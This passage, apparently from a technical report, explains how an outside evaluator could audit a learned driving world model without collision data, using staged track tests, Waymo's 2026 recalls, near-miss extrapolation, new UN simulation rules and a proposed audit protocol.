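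The evaluator can improve its chances of finding missed dangers by choosing some cases deliberately. Of the 30 tests, 20 could be random and ten could be the most suspicious cases, such as predicted stops with little room to spare or streets where the ice is hard to see. A single collision among those ten would refute a claim that the model is reliable on ice, but the evaluator can use only the random tests to estimate how common missed dangers are. The developer has to commit to its predictions before any of the tests begin.

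Repeating a test is worthwhile mainly when its result contradicts the model, because repeats show whether the result was a fluke of the staging. They shouldn't count as new cases. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up one scene, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. The same crew could therefore set up a single scene and run it 40 times in less than two working days, but every change of street or ice would add time.

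### What can't be staged

The delivery vehicle is fairly easy to stage because it is slow. The part of GoMentum that Fremont and colleagues used limits cars to under 30 miles per hour. A truck at motorway speed needs much more room, and hitting even a soft obstacle could wreck equipment or endanger a safety driver. Testing the truck at lower speeds is a poor substitute, because at motorway speed the software has less time to react and braking distance grows with the square of speed.

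Dummies like the one at GoMentum look like people to a car's sensors, but they don't show what an impact would do to a human body. A staged collision can confirm whether the car hits the dummy and at what speed. If the planner chooses between two collisions by comparing their predicted injuries, the evaluator needs separate evidence for those predictions.

Surprising behavior is also difficult to stage. The dummy at GoMentum moved along a straight line and hesitated for a programmed time, whatever the car did, whereas a real pedestrian may see the vehicle and jump back. Evaluators can stage only dangers that a person or the model has already identified.

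Crowds are impractical to stage because too many things have to move at once. Urtasun compares staging even one complicated scene to coordinating a film stunt, and argues that props can't reproduce the volume of interactions in real traffic. Mixed reality can fill a track with virtual people, but the simulator generates their behavior, so the test can't show whether a real crowd would behave differently.

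## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Vehicles in service encounter crowds, high speeds and startled pedestrians, which are hard to stage. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Operation on that scale produces records of near misses, crashes, recalls and disengagements, which are moments when a human takes over from the driving software. Police forces and insurers also hold long records of crashes by human drivers. None of these records was made to test a world model, and most lack something that such a test needs.

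An evaluator tests a world model by comparing its prediction, given a starting situation and the actions taken, with the actual outcome. A disengagement usually leaves that outcome unknown, because the human steps in before it happens. The developer can use the world model to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the result comes from the model under audit, so it can't be evidence that the model is accurate. Waymo describes using its world model for similar what-if questions, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have driven on.

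Crash rates measure the performance of the whole vehicle, not just the accuracy of the world model. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports Waymo's own figure from November 2025 of 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. A cautious policy with good sensors could produce such figures even if the developer's world model predicted collisions poorly.

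### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce laser scans as well as camera images. Engineers can set the vehicle's movements, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the stagnant water.

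Waymo trusts the model beyond its own fleet data because Genie 3 was first trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Most driving simulators, the company argues, learn only from what one fleet has recorded. This argument is plausible up to a point, since the cyclone experiments showed that a model can apply what it learned in one ocean basin to another. But videos of floods rarely record how deep the water was, so a model could learn what a flooded street looks like without learning at what depth a particular car begins to float.

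The announcement supports the claim with example videos. As The Decoder noted, it contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. A Chinese commentary on world models and Waymo's recalls from July, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), doesn't cite any either. Waymo may well have internal results. It can already run the model along the route of a recorded drive, where the real outcome is known, and it could offer a better public test by publishing how often the model's outcome differs from the real one.

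### The recalls of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to Waymo, the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross.

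In February, Waymo showed a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, and in April one of its cars drove into a flood. Several different faults could have caused the accident, so the two events may be unrelated.

| Possible fault | What would have happened | Is the world model wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car detected the water but misjudged its depth | No |
| Planning | The software treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger | No |
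| Test selection | Engineers simulated slow flooded streets but not fast ones | No |
| World model | Simulated cars got through water that would sweep away a real one, so the software passed its tests | Yes |

The filing rules out a complete failure to detect the water, but it does not rule out other causes. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, and the filing does not mention simulation. The recall covers software in production since March 2022, and the filing does not indicate whether Waymo used the new world model to train or test that software. The published scene also differs from the accident because it shows stagnant water in a cul-de-sac, which would not push a car sideways.

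Waymo immediately kept its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This restriction narrows the cars' operating conditions, as a developer might narrow a declared envelope, and it works whichever fault was responsible. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

Waymo's construction-zone recall in June covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in the May events the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

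That "and/or" covers two different faults. DoNews notes that failing to recognise a closure looks like a perception problem, while recognising it and ranking it below another hazard is closer to a planning problem. It also warns against reading the recall simply as a defect in the world model. The remedy doesn't show whether the fault was in perception, planning or both, because it both improved recognition and changed the priorities.

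Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back in the autumn. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's regulator said the latest incidents followed corrective actions taken after May. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

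Waymo judged that the June update was enough, but whatever evidence it used didn't predict these events. If that evidence included rollouts from the world model, they would be more useful to an auditor than the recall itself, because Waymo would have made those predictions before anyone knew the outcome. The auditor could ask for every construction-zone rollout that Waymo ran before 25 June, with its date, and compare the predicted rate of wrong entries with the rate on the road that autumn. School buses may offer a similar comparison, because most of the illegal passes under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

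One of the November recalls does have a published cause. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without a signal and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software didn't retain the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The known fault is therefore in the driving software. Even a perfectly accurate world model could have exposed it only if someone had thought to simulate an officer disappearing behind traffic.

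### Estimating collisions from near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, and evaluators can use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to extrapolate from near misses to collisions. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, which reaches zero at contact. The evaluator records the lowest time to collision in each encounter, then studies the encounters in which it fell below a threshold *u*, such as one second.

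For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which the values fall below a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Extending this distribution down to zero gives

P(contact) ≈ ζ × (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ζ is the share of encounters below the threshold, σ sets the scale of the shortfalls, and ξ determines how quickly the most extreme shortfalls become rarer. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes exp(−*u*/σ). The earlier extrapolation from stops within 2 metres and 1 metre is an example, because each metre closer made the event ten times rarer.

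Suppose pedestrians have stepped into the road in front of the delivery vehicle 10,000 times, and it has hit none of them. In 200 of these encounters, the time to collision fell below one second, by an average of 0.2 seconds. This average shortfall equals σ/(1 − ξ), so several pairs of σ and ξ fit it equally well.

| ξ | σ (seconds) | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.24 | 1 in 389,000 encounters |
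| −0.1 | 0.22 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 in 4,100 |

The individual shortfalls contain only slightly more information about ξ than their average does. With 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data could hardly distinguish the last three rows. If ξ were 0.14, at the upper end of the 95 per cent interval around zero, the estimate would be about 1 in 3,500. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 3,300 from the clean record alone. The fit therefore provides a best guess, which counting cannot, but in this example its worst case is barely better than the limit from counting.

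The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme near misses. Waymo's accident with the police officer fits this assumption poorly. Earlier stops at hand-directed junctions would probably have looked safe, so a fit to them would not have shown that the car could fail to retain a hand signal. The San Antonio flood involved no other road user, so time to collision is undefined.

Mixing road surfaces is also a problem, because the fit treats encounters with the same lowest time to collision as equally close. If the delivery vehicle brakes as hard as the surface allows from 5 metres per second, a lowest time to collision of one second means that it stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian on tarmac but only half a metre short on ice. An evaluator with enough icy near misses should fit them separately.

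The extrapolation is more useful for testing a world model than for estimating the true collision rate. The evaluator runs the same policy in closed loop through 10,000 simulated encounters, with the same mix of speeds, distances and surfaces as the real ones, and fits the simulated near misses in the same way. Suppose 200 encounters again fall below one second, but by an average of 0.12 seconds instead of 0.2. With ξ at zero in both fits, the estimated collision rate in simulation is one in 208,000 encounters, which is 28 times lower than the estimate from the real near misses. The difference between the averages is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator has therefore found, without observing any collisions, that the model is too optimistic close to the limit.

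Auditors can also use the world model to check the assumption behind the extrapolation, because simulated collisions harm nobody. The near misses in this example imply 48 collisions in 10 million simulated encounters. If the model produces 500, most of its collisions have causes that don't show up in its near misses, and the same may be true on the road. If it produces about 48, the assumption holds inside the model, but the check would still miss any cause of collisions that the model never learned.

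### Reconstructing human crashes

Human drivers crash on ice every winter, and their crashes are the closest substitute for the failure data the delivery company lacks. Investigators can often reconstruct the last few seconds from skid marks, damage, video and the speed the car recorded. The evaluator can start the world model just before the crash, give it the driver's actions and see whether it predicts the impact. The share of crashes the model fails to predict measures its optimism on these cases. Crash files contain no successful stops, so the evaluator has to find those elsewhere to measure false alarms.

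A reconstruction can rely on the same assumption it is being used to test. For example, if a car left skid marks 12.5 metres long on ice before coming to rest, its initial speed was 5 metres per second if it slowed by 1 metre per second each second, but 6.1 if it slowed by 1.5. An investigator who assumes the grip to calculate the speed can't then use that speed to check whether the model's estimate of grip is correct. A speed recorded by the car can be used for this check because it doesn't depend on the assumed grip.

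Developers may also use reconstructed crashes to test their own policy, putting it in place of the human driver to see whether it would have avoided the crash. This assumes that the simulation is accurate. Nobody can check the result against reality, because the policy was not driving in the real crash.

Video could supply many more cases. Waymo claims that its world model can turn footage from an ordinary camera into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected. An evaluator could give the model the opening seconds of a dashcam clip and compare its continuation with the crash that followed. The clips should be newer than the model's training data, since Genie 3 may have learned from older ones. The sample would also be skewed, because spectacular crashes are more likely to be posted online. A family car on winter tyres stops differently from a small delivery vehicle, so the results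 would apply to the delivery vehicle only with some correction for its weight, tyres and brakes.

### World Engine

Developers can also use near misses for training. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that finds dangerous moments in driving logs, generates variations of them and trains a driving policy on the results. DoNews attributes the work to Li Hongyang's team at the University of Hong Kong, working with Huawei and Tsinghua University.

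The researchers begin with a policy that imitates human drivers. They run it through recorded scenes and pick out those in which its planned path hits something or leaves the road. For each of these scenes they build a three-dimensional reconstruction that can show the street from new camera positions. A learned behaviour model then generates new movements for the surrounding traffic, and the researchers can steer it towards outcomes such as a sudden cut-in. Finally, they train the policy to maximise

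E[ R − λ Σ KL(π ‖ π₀) ],

where R is a reward for safe, comfortable progress, π is the new policy and π₀ is the original one. The second term penalises the policy for departing too far from its ordinary driving, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training also mixes in real logs.

Only part of this simulator is a learned world model in the sense used here. The public version learns to predict the behaviour of other road users, but a hand-written formula moves the policy's own car, so it would not learn from the logs how far a vehicle slides on ice.

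The policy completed 88.9 per cent of 288 difficult scenes held back from training without colliding or leaving the road, up from 73.7 per cent. These runs used World Engine's own simulator, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors could also have scored well. A separate test scored the planned paths against recorded scenes, without generating reactions from other traffic. The score on rare cases rose from 47.1 to 59.8 out of 100, which is evidence that some of the improvement holds outside the simulator.

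The researchers then applied the method to a policy that Huawei had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. They tested it on Huawei's quality-assurance platform, which is also a simulator but runs the policy on the computer used in production cars. In 643 cut-in cases, collisions fell by 45.5 per cent, while events with a dangerously short time to collision fell by only 13.4 per cent. A developer who estimated collisions from near misses, assuming a fixed ratio between them, would have badly underestimated the improvement. The strength of this result depends on the number of collisions, because a fall of 45.5 per cent could mean a drop from 11 to 6, which might be luck, or from 110 to 60, which would be stronger evidence.

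The Huawei policy had only one test on real roads, and it was short. The new policy drove about 200 kilometres around Shanghai without an intervention, while the old one needed a single intervention, when it tried to accelerate as a neighbouring car began to merge. This result is weak evidence that the gains transfer to real driving, although the researchers cite it as support for that claim. If the two policies were equally good, a single intervention was as likely to happen with the old one as with the new one. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention are also compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

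Even a convincing improvement on the road would only be indirect evidence that the behaviour model predicts traffic accurately. A policy trained against unrealistically aggressive drivers might learn to keep longer gaps, which would also make it safer among real drivers. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did best in the real game after training in a version of its learned model with added randomness. The World Engine researchers acknowledge that their behaviour model doesn't reproduce all real interactions well, especially those with pedestrians and cyclists. They also note that the system can't discover a type of danger that no log contains.

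An evaluator could use the Shanghai incident to test the behaviour model directly. The neighbouring driver started to change lanes and then abruptly gave up. The evaluator could give the model the seconds before that moment, along with the test car's actual movements, generate a thousand continuations and count how many show the driver giving up. A single incident would be weak evidence, but over several hundred near misses held back from training, reactions to which the model assigns a 10 per cent probability should happen about 10 per cent of the time if its probabilities are accurate.

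## How an outside evaluator can audit a model

Most of the methods described so far depend on the developer's cooperation. New international rules will give regulators grounds to demand some of it from the makers of driverless vehicles.

### Rules for simulated evidence

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two closely related sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk, and any virtual tools they use for testing must meet credibility criteria.

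Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation applies in a country only if that country brings it into its own law, which it may decline to do, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

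In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, who works for the simulation vendor rFpro, lists what the draft rules required of simulations. The manufacturer had to document where its simulation applies, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. It also had to estimate numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft stated that quality should be proportionate to the risk, but it set no minimum accuracy.

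The rules also require evidence that the tests cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes a provision under which assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. Simulated tests can therefore fill a gap in the road tests. If the delivery company had driven on hardly any icy streets, it might submit tests on 10,000 simulated ones. These could count towards coverage even if the model predicted the wrong amount of grip, which would leave the credibility criteria as the pedestrian's only protection.

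It is less clear how those criteria apply to a learned world model. Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the regulation technology neutral, so it presumably covers learned simulators as well as hand-coded ones. But the accounts by UN News, London and Foretellix don't mention any provisions specific to learned simulators, and some of the requirements fit them badly. In a conventional simulator, numerical error is the gap between the computer's approximate solution and the exact solution of the simulator's equations. A learned model may have no equations of motion to solve, so an evaluator couldn't use a small numerical error to rule out a predicted stopping distance on ice that is 10 metres too short. Explaining the differences from real results would expose that mistake, but only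 if someone had real results on ice.

Regulators are still working out how to assess simulated evidence. Minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, describe the regulations as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements that it has no provision for assessing. Another proposal summarised on the site says assessors may run their confirmatory tests in simulation. If they used the developer's own world model, those tests would repeat the model's errors instead of checking for them.

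A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, gives assessors a method for judging how well a simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how they use it. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the result can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements. For the delivery vehicle, an assessor might compare predicted and measured stopping distances to judge performance, and would also check whether anyone was relying on the model for icy streets. Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the standard, said it hoped the standard would develop to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests it doesn't fully cover them yet.

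The underlying approach is older. An earlier United Nations regulation, for driver-assistance systems, already has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tools. Before that, engineers used verification, validation and accreditation, a practice Oefinger and colleagues trace to the 1990s. It requires only enough realism for a declared use, much as the ISO standard considers use as well as performance. However, this practice depends on having an independent reference to compare the simulator with. Before the ISO standard came out, Oefinger and colleagues argued that nobody had adapted such methods to a model that generates futures for which no recording exists.

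### The admissibility ladder

The proposal defines five levels, L0 to L4. Each level requires the evidence of the levels below it, and a success or failure in the model counts as evidence about the real system only at L4.

L0 concerns generation quality. The developer shows that the model's video looks plausible and stays stable over time. The usual measure is the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated clips with those of real ones. A model that fails L0 can't be used to run tests, but passing isn't evidence that its predictions are accurate.

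At L1, the model has to respond to actions. If the delivery vehicle brakes in one rollout and steers into the snowbank in another, the two videos should differ accordingly. The evidence is a set of rollouts that vary systematically with the commanded action, though all of them can still be physically wrong.

L2 adds requirements based on the declared envelope, the range of conditions the model is meant to cover. Within this envelope, the model's reactions must agree with real behaviour, such as measured braking, over a stated rollout length. The system must also detect and refuse inputs from outside the envelope. Oefinger and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction or disagreement within an ensemble to detect them. For example, a model whose envelope goes no lower than 3 °C should refuse an icy street, but it can do so only if it recognises the ice.

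L3 concerns whether the policy or the model caused a simulated failure. If a simulated vehicle hits a pedestrian, for example, the policy may have braked too late, or the model may have moved the pedestrian half a metre forward for no reason. The developer needs a list of the model's characteristic errors outside its envelope and a procedure for separating them from the policy's mistakes. The developer has to calibrate both against records of real failures, such as disengagements.

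L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes inside the envelope. Outside the envelope, an evaluator cannot accept any conclusion drawn from the model, at any level.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They gave each model 400 commands, 50 for each of eight kinds of manoeuvre, and used a separate network to work out what the car had done in each video.

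| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

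Vista made better-looking video than Epona but followed actions less well. Both passed L1, where guessing would match the commanded manoeuvre only 12.5 per cent of the time. Both were poor at starting and stopping, which is worrying because a vehicle's safety depends on stopping.

Comparing two models shows that visual quality and action-following can diverge, but not how often they do. The comparison was also slightly uneven because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated the Epona videos themselves through a converter. The network that measured the paths was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real video, which is too little to explain the gap between the models.

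A bigger limitation for rare failures is that these scores compare the video with the command, not with a real car's motion. Suppose the commanded path has the delivery vehicle stopping within 2.5 metres on ice, but the real vehicle would slide for another 10 metres. A model that showed the vehicle following the commanded path exactly would still get a perfect score. An evaluator should therefore give the model pedal and steering commands where possible, and compare its videos with the measured motion of a real vehicle. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this part of L2 or the detection and refusal of unfamiliar inputs.

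They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the ladder as a whole. Its five levels may be insufficient or in the wrong order. General methods for declaring a training envelope and detecting departures from it don't exist yet, and L3 needs real failure data, which are scarce.

The order of the levels seems to be a problem for the delivery company. Without failure data it can't reach L3, so its model's predictions could never count as evidence, even about ordinary driving on dry roads, where it has plenty of real outcomes. L4 may also be too easy to reach, because a model can predict success rates fairly well while being wrong about the failures. In WorldFailBench, the model with the best correlation was wrong about the stage at which policies fail. For rare dangers, an evaluator should ask for the number of missed dangers as well as a correlation.

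### Levels of access

Oefinger and colleagues treat the action-coverage gap as a problem of off-policy evaluation, which means judging one policy with data collected by another. An evaluator who can only run the model cannot find this gap, because finding it requires knowing what the planner does and what the logs contain.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Compare the developer's claims with its own records | Whether the model behaves as described |
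| Queries | Submit scenes and actions, and examine the rollouts | Which version is answering, its latent states and its training data |
| Weights | Run a private copy, compare latent states and search for actions the model overrates | Whether the data contain similar cases |
| Weights and training data | Count relevant records and look for test cases among them | What happens in real conditions missing from the data |

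### Fixing the version, envelope and inventory

There seems to be no published procedure for auditing a learned world model without failure data. The eight steps below combine the ladder and the simulation rules with methods from earlier sections, and nobody has tried the combination. Suppose the delivery company now claims its model is valid on ice, and the town sends an evaluator who has no recordings of collisions.

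The evaluator first asks the developer to freeze the version being audited and supply a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The hash should also cover the planner that uses the model and any settings that affect predictions, such as the sampling temperature. An evaluator with the weights can recompute the hash at any time, but one with only query access can't tell which model is producing the answers. Sending the same hundred queries at the start and end of the audit would reveal a careless substitution, but a developer could save the old answers and return them. The developer could also freeze an unusually cautious model for the audit and use a different one to train the policy in its vehicles, so the evaluator needs training records that connect the hash to that policy.

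The evaluator next examines the declared envelope and an inventory of the training data. The envelope might be "all road surfaces down to −10 °C, at up to 5 metres per second, for five seconds ahead". The inventory counts the records for each combination of speed, surface, temperature, braking and steering. A developer that chooses the categories can hide a gap without lying. For example, "braking below 3 °C" might contain 40,000 records, nearly all of them gentle stops on dry tarmac. The evaluator should therefore choose the categories and include wheel slip, which can reveal ice that the cameras missed. The inventory should also describe any videos used to pretrain the model.

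Without access to the data, the evaluator has to take these counts largely on trust. The evaluator can partly check them by having the developer commit to a numbered list of records, then requesting a few hundred at random. A developer may also narrow the envelope until the model passes. That is a good outcome if the vehicles then stay inside the narrower envelope, as Waymo's cars did when the company kept them off flood-prone roads.

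At the third step, the evaluator can submit starting scenes and actions. They might film one of the town's streets when it is dry and again when it is icy, then have the model predict the result of hard braking on each. If the predicted stopping distances are the same, the model has a fault. Query access is enough to find the fault, but not to tell whether the encoder discarded the information about the ice or the model failed to use it, because both would produce the same rollouts.

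The developer can also learn from the queries which streets the evaluator is interested in. It could add those streets to the training data, or recognise the audit's scenes and answer them with a more cautious model. The evaluator can prevent both by running a frozen copy of the model on a computer it controls. If the developer refuses to allow this, the evaluator can hold back the decisive scenes until the model has been frozen, then mix them in with a few thousand ordinary ones.

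### Choosing actions that the logs lack

In the fourth step, the evaluator runs the planner through simulated icy encounters, records its choices and looks for similar records in the inventory. The criteria for similarity must be agreed beforehand, such as the same surface, a speed within half a metre per second and a brake command within a tenth of full pressure. Suppose the planner chooses an action with no similar record in 10,000 of 160,000 encounters. The action-coverage gap is then one choice in sixteen, and the evaluator should test those 10,000 encounters.

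An evaluator who can query the world model but not the planner cannot do this calculation. The evaluator can instead test a regular grid of brake and steering commands, but this wastes tests on actions the planner would never choose and may miss the narrow range it tends to choose.

A developer who learns which actions are missing from its data may collect examples of them. Braking hard on many empty icy roads and adding the results to the data would improve the model. But if the developer collects data only on the test track, the model may learn little beyond that track's ice. The evaluator can make this narrower approach much less useful by choosing the tracks and starting speeds at random after the model is frozen.

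### Sealing predictions and scoring outcomes

Suppose the model predicts a collision in 200 of the 10,000 encounters and a safe stop in the other 9,800. The evaluator randomly selects 10 of the predicted collisions and 30 of the predicted safe stops to stage with a dummy on an icy track. Before any test, someone other than the developer stores the predictions where neither the developer nor the evaluator can change them, so the developer can't claim afterwards that the model had predicted the result.

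Both sides also have to agree on what counts as predicting a collision. The natural threshold is the one the planner uses. If the planner rejects any action with more than a 2 per cent chance of contact, then a prediction above 2 per cent counts as predicting a collision. A developer could lower that threshold to look careful, but its vehicles would then drive more cautiously.

Sealed predictions are harder to use in staged tests, because a real test never starts exactly as planned. The vehicle may arrive at 4.6 metres per second instead of 5, or the dummy may set off late, and predictions made for the planned start would then describe a different case. An evaluator with a frozen copy of the model can run it again after the test from the measured starting conditions. This is as good as a sealed prediction if both sides fixed the random seeds and the scoring rule beforehand, because nobody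 can then change the frozen model's output.

If the evaluator has query access, the developer would have to produce the second prediction after the outcome was known. The evaluator can avoid this by collecting a grid of sealed predictions in advance. Four speeds and nine distances to the pedestrian give 36 predictions per test, and the evaluator later uses the one whose speed and distance are closest to those in the test.

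Recorded actions can reveal the outcome, so the evaluator should test the model itself with commands fixed in advance, such as full braking until the vehicle stops. The evaluator can then run separate closed-loop tests of the policy.

In the sixth step, people score the outcomes without knowing the predictions. On the track this can be simple, since a sensor on the dummy can register contact. Decisions about invalid tests leave more room for bias. If the dummy's motor stalls, someone should decide whether the run counts before seeing what the model predicted. A developer could also argue for a repeat whenever a result went against its model, so the protocol should allow repeats only for faults listed in advance. Anyone judging the model's videos, in turn, shouldn't know what happened on the track. If the developer releases only its own verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for each query, nobody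 outside can check the videos.

### Reporting the results and repeating the audit

Suppose the 40 tests turn out as follows.

| Prediction | Contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 8 | 2 |
| Safe stop | 2 | 28 |

The seventh step is to report missed dangers and false alarms separately and apply their rates to the groups from which the evaluator drew the cases. The model was right in 36 of 40 tests on ice, but this 90 per cent accuracy doesn't show how many dangers it misses. If eight in ten predicted collisions are real, about 160 of the 200 in that group are real. If two in 30 predicted safe stops end in contact, about 650 of the 9,800 in that group do. The model therefore misses about 650 of 810 dangers, an optimism of 80 per cent.

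That figure is uncertain because it depends on only two missed dangers. The 90 per cent interval for their share of the predicted safe stops runs from 1.2 to 19.5 per cent, which puts the optimism between roughly 42 and 92 per cent even if the 160 is exact. The model would be unfit to choose actions on ice anywhere in that range. The evaluator should publish the upper limit of 19.5 per cent along with the count, and state that the limit applies to icy encounters in which the planner chose an action missing from the logs. The limit does not measure how often such encounters occur.

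An evaluator who couldn't run the model in bulk would not know that it predicts only 200 collisions in 10,000 encounters, and couldn't do this calculation. The report should also include the number of cases the model refused, because a developer could otherwise improve the model's results by having it refuse difficult scenes during the audit and accept them in service.

The last step is to repeat the audit after updates. Rerunning the 40 recorded tests through the new version takes little effort, but once the developer has the outcomes, it can train on them. The evaluator can release half of the tests to help the developer fix the model and keep the other half secret. The secret half still becomes less useful over time, because the developer learns something about it from each pass or fail.

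Even with fresh tests each time, repeated attempts make a bad model more likely to pass. If 5 per cent of the stops a model predicts to be safe end in contact, the model has a 21 per cent chance of passing 30 tests of those predictions without an error. A developer who submitted five equally bad versions, each with fresh tests, would have about a 70 per cent chance that at least one passed. The published result should therefore list every version submitted, including those that failed.

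### Cost, secrecy and security

A developer can reasonably object that this is expensive. At GoMentum's rate of eight people for half a day per scene, setting up 40 separate scenes would take 160 person-days. Repeating them after every monthly update would occupy eight or nine people full-time, which might put a small delivery company out of business.

The Netherlands has proposed an approach that takes less work, for AI in vehicles generally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, regulators would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, without having to approve each new model again. This could catch lost records or an untested release, but it would probably miss the tarmac model, because a company can follow every procedure and still have no logs of hard braking on ice.

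Doing fewer full audits would partly reduce the cost. Using ten scenes with four cases each would cut the setup to 40 days of labour, but results from the same scene would be less independent, so the bounds should be wider. After a small update, the evaluator could compare the old and new versions on several thousand fixed scenes and return to the track only if the predictions had changed. The developer can also avoid the icy tests by leaving ice out of the envelope and parking its vehicles when the streets freeze. If a claim about ice is commercially worth making, it seems fair for the developer to pay for testing it.

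A developer may want to keep weights and driving data secret because they are valuable and because street recordings show people's faces and number plates. This is a weaker objection to an audit than to publication, since the evaluator can work at the developer's premises, on a computer with no outside connection, and leave with only counts and scores. The arrangement requires trust in the evaluator, who should answer to the town and whose pay should not depend on the result.

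An audit can be harder if the delivery company bought its world model from another firm, because the company may not have the weights or the inventory to give the evaluator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British regulators mention withheld information as a difficulty with approving driving systems separately from vehicles. The supplier could give the weights and inventory directly to the evaluator without showing them to the delivery company. If the supplier refuses, the delivery company can still use the model to look for faults, but it has little basis for a claim about icy streets.

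Security is a more serious reason for keeping some things private. Someone with unlimited queries could search for a scene in which the model wrongly predicts a safe stop, then try to recreate it on the street. Publishing the exact cases the model missed could help an attacker find such a scene. The evaluator can limit the number of queries, keep the weights off its own network and withhold the details until the developer has fixed the fault. The town still needs to know immediately that the danger involves hard braking on ice, because it may have to keep the vehicles off its streets that night.
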